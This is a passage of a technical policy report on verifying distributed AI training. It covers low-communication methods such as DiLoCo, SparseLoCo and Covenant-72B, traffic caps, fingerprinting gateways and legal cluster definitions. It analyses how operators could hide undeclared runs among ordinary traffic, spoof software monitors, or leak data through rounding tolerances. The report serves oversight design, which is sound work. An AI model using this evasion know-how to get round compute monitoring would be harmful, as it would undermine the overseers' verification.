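DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both keep the replicas synchronized, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method from a group at Google that avoids this. Each replica, or "learner", trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central program, the syncer, without ever waiting for it. The syncer averages the copies of a fragment that have arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result.

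In its tests, Google split the model into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so it sent one fragment at every step. With two bytes per entry, the trillion-parameter example would send 83 GB per step, or 67 Gbit/s on average. That is four times as much as DiLoCo sends when it synchronizes every 100 steps, but the flow is much steadier. The team also made the fragments about equal in size, which lowers the peak further.

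In ordinary training, the simultaneous stop after a failure looked like a promising sign. Decoupled DiLoCo weakens it because the other learners continue when one fails. In the paper's simulation of eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips, each chip failing about once a year, at least one learner was running practically all the time. A learner that returns after a long failure copies the current state from another learner. From outside, this large one-way transfer would look much like a checkpoint copy.

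The method also makes it riskier to assume that a training run's traffic doesn't vary with the time of day. The team simulated a day-night cycle in which spare chips became available for part of the time, so that a run with 4 learners could grow to as many as 16. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this cut training time by up to 38% with no clear loss of quality. A run that used idle chips this way could send more data at night than during the day.

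Some coordination remains, however, because the model performs worse without it. In tests on a mixture of older and newer chips, the model averaged 37.6 on vision tasks when the syncer waited for all eight learners, but 25.7 when it acted as soon as one reported. Adding a short grace period, in which more learners could report, brought the score back to 37.0. Copies of the same fragment from different sites therefore still need to arrive at around the same time. An overseer with measurements from several links might be able to detect this, though nobody appears to have tried.

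The public announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a larger saving. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s, a factor of 236. Sending each fragment once every 24 steps would explain only a factor of 24 if the precision stayed the same. Much of the rest probably comes from letting the chips keep working during transfers, which reduces the link speed needed but not the number of bytes sent. An overseer who counts bytes would therefore probably see a reduction smaller than 236-fold.

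### Sending only the largest changes

The Templar project trained Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections and concentrated on making each message smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the method, called SparseLoCo. Each participating replica, or peer, takes 30 local steps and computes how far its parameters have moved. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 entries, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block, and rounds them to 2 bits. Each kept change also needs 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block therefore takes up 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would need at 32 bits per entry, a 146-fold reduction.

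The peer stores what it leaves out, shrinks it slightly, and adds it to its changes in the next round. Small changes that keep pointing the same way will eventually add up to one large enough to send.

For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, each message is about 2 GB. The peers upload their messages to storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a program called the validator selects up to 20 of them per round. Every peer then downloads the selected messages in full. With 20 peers, each one uploads 2 GB and downloads 38 GB, whereas uploads and downloads are balanced in an ordinary all-reduce. The peers don't need to connect to each other directly, so an analyst with flow records would see many machines exchanging data with a large storage company, which is common. Cloudflare could in principle identify the accounts that became active together.

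The run's timing was very regular. Every peer computed for 20 minutes, and the exchange then took 70 seconds on average. Lidin and colleagues give this time for connections of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, but downloading 38 GB at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The figures would nearly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, so the message size is probably a safer guide to the traffic than the stated speeds.

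The same settings would shrink each message in the trillion-parameter example to 27 GB. The table compares the methods for two sites. The peak for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo is based on the assumption that the chips spend 5% of their time waiting for the exchange.

| Method in the example | Average rate each way | Peak rate | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary synchronous training | 1.6 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s or more | repeats every 10 seconds |
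| DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 16 bits per entry | 16 Gbit/s | 300 Gbit/s | a burst every 17.5 minutes |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 4 bits per entry | 4 Gbit/s | 76 Gbit/s | a burst every 17.5 minutes |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 4 bits per entry | 4 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s if evenly paced | nearly constant |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, every 24 steps, 16 bits per entry | 67 Gbit/s | 67 Gbit/s if evenly paced | nearly constant, continues when one site fails |
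| SparseLoCo, every 30 steps | 0.7 Gbit/s | 14 Gbit/s | a burst every 5 minutes |

These figures show only how much data each method would send, not whether it could train a good model with a trillion parameters.

### Next to ordinary traffic

The example run would stand out from almost all other traffic between two data centers at 1.6 Tbit/s, but not at 4 or 16 Gbit/s. The hourly checkpoint copies described earlier would use more bandwidth (31 Gbit/s each way), and a million chatbot answers generated at once would use nearly 4 Gbit/s. A run at 4 Gbit/s would use 1% of one 400 Gbit/s wavelength.

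On the busy link with 10 Tbit/s of other traffic, a steady 4 Gbit/s would add 0.04% to the total. Averaging over many rounds wouldn't help, because a steady flow has no repeating pattern to bring out. To detect it, the overseer would have to know almost exactly how much other traffic to expect. On a quiet dedicated link, the same flow would be easy to measure and would come to about 4,300 TB over 100 days. An overseer could reasonably ask the operator what it was, but couldn't tell from the traffic alone.

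Low traffic also stops being good evidence that two sites are working separately. An average of 10 Gbit/s is too low for ordinary synchronous training of the example model, but it is more than twice what Streaming DiLoCo would need.

Low-communication training also makes estimates of training compute, already very uncertain, even less reliable. Each entry could take up between 0.2 bits, SparseLoCo's average, and 32 bits, and one exchange could cover 1 to 500 steps. Together these unknowns span a factor of about 73,000, not counting uncertainty about batch size or how much of the model each token uses.

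Low rates also remove the need for new fiber. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 Gbit/s of wide-area networking. Douillard writes that existing internet connectivity between data centers could provide this. A run of this kind might leave no trace in construction permits or large new leases. But the required bandwidth is low partly because the model is small. With the same settings and equally long steps, a trillion-parameter model would need 170 to 420 Gbit/s, which is still modest for a large campus but high for a rented hall.

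Small hidden sites benefit most from the saving. With 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each of the forty rented halls in the earlier example would send 7.8 Gbit/s instead of 3.1 Tbit/s, so a 10-gigabit office connection would be just enough. SparseLoCo would greatly reduce each hall's uploads but not its downloads, because every hall would have to fetch more than 1,000 GB of messages from the 39 others each round. That would require 8.5 Gbit/s even if the rounds lasted 100 steps.

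### What developers have trained this way

Google's published tests provide the best comparison with ordinary training because the team trained the same models both ways. It trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight learners. The ordinary version averaged 70.1 on text tasks and 58.7 on vision tasks, and the decoupled version averaged 69.8 and 58.8, so any loss was tiny. One of the sparse models the team tested averaged 68.4 on text with ordinary training and 67.9 with Decoupled DiLoCo, but the Decoupled DiLoCo average was also 68.4 when the team added simulated hardware failures. Differences of this size are probably noise.

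Covenant-72B was a much larger run. Training its 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Lidin and colleagues compare it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional clusters on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 to Llama 2's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 to 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. This comparison is much looser because the models learned from different data, so the scores can't show how much the compression reduced quality, if at all. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

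Covenant-72B shows how quickly the methods are improving. INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, used DiLoCo with 8-bit messages. Its peers computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes, so they were training 82% of the time. Covenant's peers were training 94.5% of the time, although their model was seven times larger and they synchronized more often. Lidin and colleagues say that synchronizing only every 100 steps, as INTELLECT-1 did, makes the model worse.

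Two other projects have reached 100 billion parameters without completing a full training run. Import AI (2025) reports on DiLoCoX, whose developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model in a cluster where they capped the connections between replicas at 1 Gbit/s. They claim DiLoCoX ran 357 times faster than ordinary all-reduce, with negligible harm to training. The speedup is mostly due to how slow ordinary training is on such a connection, where a single gradient, at two bytes per entry, would take almost half an hour to send.

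In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early run that split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 pipeline stages, each on a single GPU, with the GPUs scattered around the world. He claims the run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. No participant in a pipeline has to hold the whole model, but the stages have to keep passing intermediate results to each other. An overseer who looked only for rare exchanges of updates could therefore miss such a run.

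| Run | Parameters | Sites and network | Training compute | Compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, controlled test | 5 billion | 8 learners | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | text 69.8 against 70.1, vision 58.8 against 58.7 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four-region run | 12 billion | 4 US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s | not stated | no separate score |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 sites, internet | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | no controlled comparison |
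| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | up to 20 peers at a time, internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | mixed results against Llama 2 70B |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | one cluster, emulated 1 Gbit/s | partial run | developers claim negligible loss |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 16 pipeline stages, internet | early run | company claims 65% of the speed |

The FLOP figures use the earlier estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

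### Whether it would work at the frontier

People who work on these methods expect them to keep working at larger scales. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied scaling laws for DiLoCo, formulas that predict a model's quality from the size of the run, and found that results improve predictably as models grow. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports the same for its own method, which matched ordinary training with dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The team argues that the largest runs gain the most from the method and lose the least quality. Epoch AI's finding that training over the internet grows about twentyfold a year also supports this expectation. At that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than two years.

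But a frontier-scale run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B, and over 3,000 times the compute of Google's 5-billion-parameter comparison. A scaling law that is accurate within the tested range can still fail that far outside it. Epoch AI itself doubts that volunteer projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, regardless of the trend line. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributing peers on average, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the same time, it would have needed about 3,500 peers.

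The number of replicas may matter more than the size of the model. While replicas train alone, they drift apart, and their changes partly cancel out in the average, which becomes harder to manage with more replicas. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team replaced plain averaging with a rule that averages the size and direction of the changes separately, and reports that this helps as the number of learners grows. Its tests used 8 learners, or up to 16 for part of a run, and Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 peers, so these tests don't show what would happen with hundreds.

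This objection is much stronger for hidden sites than for known ones. Two large campuses need only two replicas, and Google has already used eight successfully. The remaining question for such campuses is whether the methods work for very large models, and the trend so far is favourable. Someone who spread a frontier run over hundreds of small sites would need far more replicas than anyone in these projects has used, and each site would have to hold the whole model. At 14 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes about 14 TB of memory, or roughly 80 B200s per site unless the software stores some of the data off the chips. A pipeline like Orion's doesn't need the whole model at each site, but it has to send data much more often.

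On current evidence, an overseer shouldn't assume that reducing traffic has serious drawbacks for developers. It takes some engineering effort, but at the model sizes Google tested, it lowered quality little or not at all. Serious drawbacks remain possible for frontier models only because nobody has published a full comparison at that scale.

### Saving bandwidth and avoiding notice

Developers have innocent reasons to use these methods besides saving bandwidth. Decoupled DiLoCo copes better with broken hardware. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, it kept 88% of available computing time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue. It also lets a developer combine different generations of chips and use spare ones wherever they are. Google published its method and advertised these benefits, so an overseer would be wrong to treat low-communication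 training as a sign of concealment.

A developer who wanted to avoid notice could use the same methods, and the low data rates would make the run easier to hide among ordinary traffic. Byte counts would not distinguish this developer from one who was not trying to hide, so the overseer would need other evidence, such as whether the developer had declared the run.

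## Measuring traffic at the data center with the operator's agreement

An operator that lets an overseer install equipment can remove several obstacles that an outside observer faces. It can show the overseer every link leaving a site, including links over its own fiber. It can let the overseer measure traffic before the optical equipment encrypts it and adds filler, and it can keep records of what the traffic was for. In return, the operator will insist that the equipment doesn't slow its chips or expose its models and its customers' data.

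### Counting, capping and fingerprinting

An overseer with access to the site boundary can count the traffic, cap it, or record fingerprints of it. To count it, the overseer meters each link, logging how many bytes pass and when. To cap it, the parties install a device or software that enforces a bandwidth limit, a maximum data rate between groups of chips or between sites.

Fingerprinting starts with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. A processor beside the tap turns each stretch of data into a hash, a short code that can't be turned back into the data. Anyone with the same data can compute the same hash. The overseer keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the overseer picks some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared work created it.

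| Mechanism | What the parties have to trust | What the overseer learns | What it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | the meters | volume and timing | how much data crossed the boundary, but not why |
| Capping | the limiters | little more than that the limit held | that the sites could not have exchanged more than the limit allows |
| Fingerprinting | the taps, and the place where the parties later check the data | hashes, and the result of each check | that the sampled traffic came from declared work |

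A single unmonitored fiber defeats any of these mechanisms, so they all depend on inspectors who can search the building for extra cables.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of capping traffic to the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, a small group of chips with fast connections to each other and no easy way to network with other chips. Such a group can answer users' requests on its own, but it can't contribute much to a large training run, because many groups would have to exchange gradients. AI companies already have another reason to cap outgoing traffic. A frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a cap makes it harder to steal, and Anthropic includes one in its security measures.

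### A test with four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a test of whether traffic between machines can be used to distinguish training from inference. They rented two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and connected them with a 100 Gbit/s link. A small program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a database.

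For training, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller sparse model across both machines. For inference, they ran models that produce text, images and five-second videos. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, synchronizing the two machines only every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
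| DiLoCo | none most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Images | bursts of up to 700 kB/s |
| Video | bursts below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps than for images |
| Text | about 10 kB/s |

One of their charts shows ordinary training at about 1 GB/s, but even that is 100,000 times the figure for text. The gap would probably be a little smaller for a typical multi-site run, because two sites would normally each hold a full copy of the model and exchange only gradients. In this test, the software split the model's parameters across the two machines, so it also had to fetch parameters over the link in every step.

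Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose raising an alert when traffic stays above 1 MB/s or when more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the 1 MB/s threshold, so the monitor flagged it. This is good evidence that a strict threshold on a quiet link can detect the simplest form of DiLoCo. The researchers didn't test Streaming DiLoCo, whose traffic is smoother.

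They also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s. At that rate, the 10 TB from the ordinary run would take almost four months to cross the link, while the 100 GB from the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours. For a model this small, the limit therefore rules out ordinary training but only delays low-communication training. It would delay larger models more, since a single update of the trillion-parameter example, at 4 bits per entry, would take nearly six days to send.

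The test had other limitations. Each model fit on a single machine or part of one, so inference produced almost no traffic between machines beyond requests and answers. Companies spread their largest models over dozens of chips that exchange data constantly, so a cap would have to apply at the boundary of the whole group. Loading a model also exceeded the threshold, so the parties would have to allow rare one-way transfers or route them through a server that the overseer trusts. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, although the hourly total would catch large ones. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or fine-tuning methods that change only a small share of the parameters, and they warn that a cap may not stop either.

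The most serious weakness is that the monitor is a program on the operator's own machines, so an operator with something to hide could report false measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the monitor "trivially spoofable". They suggest that special hardware could sign the readings, but they didn't build it. They tested only whether they could distinguish training from inference using measurements that hadn't been falsified.

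### From two machines to a whole site

The 1 MB/s threshold does not work for links between sites, because the lawful traffic of thousands of machines adds up to more than that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that even a group of 72 modern chips serving a large language model would send and receive about 1.4 MB/s.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a busy site with 100,000 chips sends about 40 GB/s, or 320 Gbit/s, which is 40,000 times the threshold. Nearly all of this is formatting, because software that displays a chatbot's answer word by word adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates 600 Gbit/s for a site with 200,000 chips, which is almost the same rate per chip.

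A limit at the site boundary has to leave room for this traffic. The table compares it with the trillion-parameter example.

| Traffic at the boundary of a site | Average rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary synchronous training | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Answers from 100,000 chips, with formatting | 320 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, every 100 steps, 4 bits per entry | 4 Gbit/s |
| Answers from 100,000 chips, at 2 bytes per token | 3.2 Gbit/s |

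With a limit of 320 Gbit/s, each exchange of 2 TB would take 50 seconds instead of 10, so ordinary training would take about five times as long. The same limit would be 80 times the bandwidth that the Streaming DiLoCo run needs. An overseer could ask the operator to strip the formatting from the answers before they leave the building, but the lawful traffic would still be about as heavy as the training traffic, not counting images or video. Cankaya cautions that nobody outside the companies knows what else enters or leaves an AI data center, and allows for a hundred times more traffic than the answers alone.

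The overseer could do better by setting a separate limit for each link. Answers go to users over the internet, so a fiber that runs only between two campuses doesn't need to carry them, and a much lower limit there wouldn't harm customers. But the operator could then send training data to the other site over the internet. To prevent this, the overseer would have to check where the internet traffic goes as well as how much there is. A low limit between campuses would also prevent an operator like Microsoft from moving ordinary work to idle chips at the other campus.

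### Limits around small groups of chips

A cap works better around small groups of chips, where lawful traffic is still light. Lucid Computing, which develops such verification systems, proposes in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* to divide a data center into "pods" of 72 chips. Each pod could send and receive at most 1 Gbit/s, averaged over a minute. Lucid estimates that even a pod working mainly on images needs no more than half that.

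The design also includes a router that assigns users' requests to pods at random. Pods can't contact each other directly, so a training program has no reliable way to send an intermediate result to the pod that needs it. Lucid claims that the two measures together would make it at least 350 times slower to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, which it takes to be ten times the size of today's largest. The reasoning runs as follows:

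1. Training such a model takes about 480 TB of memory, which fills 16 pods, so the operator has to split the layers among them.
2. Each token produces about 32 kB of intermediate results at each of the 15 boundaries between pods, once forward and once back. That is about 1 MB per token, or 0.25 MB if the operator compresses it fourfold.
3. A 1 Gbit/s link can take in about 500 such tokens per second.
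4. Only one pod in 16 can use any given result, and the router delivers at random, so about 32 tokens per second reach the right place.
5. Without the restrictions, the pod would process 12,000 tokens per second, or about 375 times as many.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has tested its assumptions. Lucid had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, generate the estimates, and says it has not built the system or let anyone attack it. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, the slowdown could shrink to about 25-fold, so Lucid wants auditors to assign the pods to routers and reshuffle them regularly. Raising the cap to 10 Gbit/s would divide every estimate by ten.

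Most importantly, the figure applies only to models too big for one pod. At Lucid Computing's estimate of 8 bytes of memory per parameter, the trillion-parameter example would fit in one pod during training. Each pod could then hold a full replica, and the pods could use DiLoCo. The 100 training steps between updates would take 17 minutes, and an update at 4 bits per entry would take 67 minutes to leave a pod at 1 Gbit/s. That would slow the run several-fold rather than 350-fold, before counting any effect of the random router. However, the run would need more than a hundred pods, and no published run has combined anywhere near that many replicas. Lucid excludes models of this size from its claim and leaves them to a later system based on fingerprints.

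The size of the group matters as much as the cap. Cankaya points out that a single Google pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending any data outside the pod.

Caps on pods restrict multi-site runs even though they don't limit the links between sites. In an ordinary run, the chips at a site first add up their gradients over the fast network inside the building, which the caps would block. At a site with 100,000 chips in about 1,400 pods, the pods could together send 1.4 Tbit/s, almost as much as the trillion-parameter example needs, but each pod would have to send its own 2 TB gradient through its own link, which would take more than four hours per step.

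However, capped pods can do little except answer requests. A model's web searches and the programs it runs would have to start outside the pod, and developers could no longer use those chips for training or most research. An agreement that allows some training would need to set aside uncapped chips for it, and the overseer would need another way to check what those chips do.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

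Fingerprints can show whether the traffic belongs to the work the operator declared, which a cap cannot do. But rival states won't trust each other's equipment. The overseer will suspect the operator of tampering with the tap, and the operator will suspect that the overseer is using it to steal secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway meant to solve this without any chip that both sides have to trust.

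The gateway sits at the edge of the data center, after the point where the operator decrypts users' requests. Outgoing traffic passes through it in stages:

1. A filter overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely and use to carry hidden messages. It fills them with random numbers to which both parties contribute. Each commits to its own number before learning the other's, so neither can control the result.
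2. The filter holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. A processor that the overseer trusts computes hashes of the contents and sends them to the overseer.
4. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything the overseer receives. The operator computes the same hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.

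Both parties still have to trust the splitters, which they can examine under a microscope, and be sure that traffic has no other way out of the building.

In the later checks, as Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the overseer picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data center. The operator, the overseer and a third party each supply some of the computers, which repeat the declared work, compare the results, and release only a verdict. If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the data exists but the repeated work gives a different result, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, and the parties need an agreed procedure to find out which.

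The overseer needs to check relatively few records. A random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But the operator has to keep everything the overseer might ask for. For a site with 100,000 chips, the gateway paper puts this at up to 1,260 petabytes (PB, or thousands of terabytes) a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

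Cankaya estimates that the hardware to tap the external links of a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of what the site cost to build, even if the site exchanged a hundred times more data with the outside world than its answers require. Taps on the networks inside the data center would cost more. He estimates that taps on the network between chips would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the site's total cost. For taps between chips and storage, his main text gives 0.3% to 0.5% and his appendix 0.6% to 0.75%. These figures exclude guards, cameras and inspections, which may well cost more than the taps.

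Chips don't always compute exactly the same answer twice, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could still hide data in them. The gateway paper estimates this leak at 0.1 bits per token, or 40 Mbit/s for a site with 200,000 chips. That would be enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days, but it is only a hundredth of what the trillion-parameter example needs with Streaming DiLoCo. The gateway restricts hidden incoming messages much less, but this wouldn't help a secret multi-site run much, because every site has to send updates as well as receive them. If the estimate is right, the gateway would be a strong barrier to using declared inference sites for an undeclared run.

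According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, nobody has built the complete gateway yet, though two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of network taps. The gateway's designers also assume that the traffic consists of requests and answers, which are small and easy to repeat, but gradients are large and hard to repeat.

### A permitted run across two sites

Suppose an agreement allows a developer to train the trillion-parameter model at two sites. The link between them has to carry 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction, which is five times the lawful output of a site with 100,000 chips. It runs over hundreds of kilometers of fiber that no inspector can watch. A cap on traffic would have to be so high that any other run of the same size could use the link too. Counting the traffic would confirm that the sites exchange about as much data as the developer declared, but a different run could produce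 the same count.

An agreement could avoid the problem by banning training across sites. Compliance would be simple to check, but the ban would restrict the largest runs, where using several sites makes the most sense.

Cankaya proposes treating each cluster as an island and requiring an explanation for all traffic that crosses its perimeter. For inference, Cankaya suggests islands of a few hundred chips. For training, either the perimeter has to enclose the whole run, or taps have to randomly sample traffic on the links that carry gradients. No perimeter can enclose two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, so each site would be its own island, and the overseer would have to check the gradients that pass between them.

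The amount of data is manageable. Cankaya recommends sampling because the networks inside a data center are fast, with about 205 Tbit/s leaving a unit of 256 chips. The link between sites carries far less because each site adds up its gradients before sending them. At Cankaya's prices, the parts to fingerprint all 1.6 Tbit/s in both directions would cost less than $50,000. A tap has to keep up with the link's full speed during bursts, but the parts would cost only about $3 million even for WhiteFiber's 111 Tbit/s link.

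The overseer can also detect changes to data on the unguarded fiber by comparing fingerprints taken before encryption at one end and after decryption at the other. If they match, nobody has added anything on the way, so no hidden third site has fed its own gradients into the run through that link. The fingerprints would still match if someone had copied the data. An undeclared site could use a copy to keep an up-to-date version of the model, but it couldn't contribute computing power to the run without a way to send something back.

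Explaining the data is harder. To check a gradient, the overseer's machines have to repeat the computation that produced it. Each site sends only a sum over the examples it processed in that step, so checking even one entry means processing all of them again. In the trillion-parameter example, which uses 63,000 H100 chips across the two sites, repeating one site's share of one step would take about 88 chip-hours. A sample of 3,200 steps would take 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the run's computing time.

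That figure assumes the machines have the exact parameters from the start of each sampled step. If the developer saved the parameters only once an hour, the machines would have to recompute 180 earlier steps on average, and the checks would take two thirds as much computing as the run itself. The developer could avoid this by keeping the gradients that the sites exchange. The machines could then start from the last saved parameters and apply the stored gradients in order, which takes very little arithmetic. Over 100 days, the exchanged data would come to about 3,500 PB. At the gateway paper's prices, the drives would cost about €62 million, or roughly 2% of the cost of the two sites, although the developer could delete data once the overseer had finished choosing samples.

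In return, the overseer could confirm figures that traffic analysis cannot provide: the bytes per gradient entry, the share of the parameters used per token and the batch size. The developer would have to declare these figures, and each successful check would confirm them for one step. Combined with a complete record of the steps, they would give the run's total compute.

Low-communication training cuts the traffic, and with it the storage, by a factor of a hundred or more. But each exchange now sums up 100 steps that a site took on its own, so one check takes 100 times as much computing, about 8,800 chip-hours. If one exchange in a hundred were misreported, a 95% chance of catching at least one would take 300 checks, which would add up to 1.7% of the run's computing time. The overseer could require the developer to save intermediate states so that each check covered fewer steps, but those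 states would have to come from inside the site because the tap on the link can't capture them.

Rounding is the most serious problem. Chips round the result of each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. The operator's stored copy can match a hash, but repeating the computation will reproduce that copy exactly only if it follows the original order throughout. Cankaya reports achieving an exact match for a model with 4 billion parameters that was answering requests. Nobody appears to have shown this for a training step spread over tens of thousands of chips.

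If the overseer has to accept near matches instead, the tolerated differences could hide a lot of data on a high-capacity link. If the check tolerates differences worth one bit in each 16-bit entry, a sixteenth of the traffic, or 100 Gbit/s, could carry undeclared data. That is 25 times what the example run needs with Streaming DiLoCo, so two sites with a permitted run could in principle use this capacity for a second, undeclared run. They would still need chips for it, so the overseer would also have to check that the declared work accounts for the computing time of the chips at each site, which no measurement on the link can show.

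## Network speed in legal definitions, and traffic beside other evidence

The speed of the link between two data centers can determine whether a rule applies to them, even if nobody measures the traffic. Some rules apply to large clusters of chips rather than to trained models, so their drafters have to define which chips belong to one cluster. Two US texts and one proposed treaty, none of them in force, use network speed to define this.

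### Three definitions of a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until Commerce set the exact conditions, which the order left to it, the requirement applied to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (Federal Register, 2023). "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B at that speed and B connects to C, all three belong to the cluster, even if A and C have no direct connection. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. That takes about 50,000 H100 chips at their peak speed for one-byte arithmetic, or about 100,000 for two-byte arithmetic.

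In September 2024, Commerce proposed its own conditions in a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The Federal Register text (2024) raises the speed threshold to "greater than 300 Gbit/s" and drops the reference to a single data center. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its limits for models and clusters. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order on which the rule was based.

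Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two speeds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 300 Gbit/s for both the order and the proposed rule, but the order's figure is 100 Gbit/s.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

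- They are "physically co-located".
- The connections between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so private individuals should rarely exceed it.

### The same two campuses under each definition

Suppose an operator splits the trillion-parameter example between two distant campuses with 31,500 H100s each. At their peak speed for one-byte arithmetic, the chips at each campus can perform 6.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, so only the two campuses together exceed 10<sup>20</sup>. The link between them could run at 1.6 Tbit/s, which ordinary synchronous training needs, or at 10 Gbit/s, which is enough for Streaming DiLoCo.

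| Text | Must the chips be in one place? | With the fast link | With the slow link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | yes | two clusters, both too small to report | two clusters, both too small to report |
| Commerce's proposed rule | no | probably one cluster, which the operator must report | two clusters, both too small to report |
| Proposed treaty | no | the operator must declare both campuses | the operator must declare both campuses |

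Under the order, the speed of a link between campuses made no difference. The proposed rule would have made fast links count, though its wording leaves some doubt. Commerce's introduction refers to "networking", but the rule refers to "data center networking", which a lawyer could read as the network inside one building.

The treaty applies to both campuses because each has far more than 16 H100s. Network speed matters under the treaty only when sites are small. For example, two server rooms with 12 H100s each exceed the limit only if they are counted together. If a 100 Gbit/s link connects them, they automatically count as one cluster. If the link carries only 1 Gbit/s, they count as one cluster only if they work together, so the overseer has to find out what the rooms are doing to tell whether the rule applies.

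Low-communication training makes any speed threshold less useful. With Streaming DiLoCo, the example run could need as little as 4 Gbit/s, which is below all three limits. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover many ordinary office connections. A test based on what the chips do together, like the treaty's last condition, won't become outdated in this way, but it is much harder to apply.

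All three speed limits apply to a link's capacity rather than its actual traffic. An overseer would therefore check them by inspecting network ports or reading leases, without measuring traffic. On dark fiber, the overseer would inspect the operator's own equipment.

### Rules that apply to the whole run

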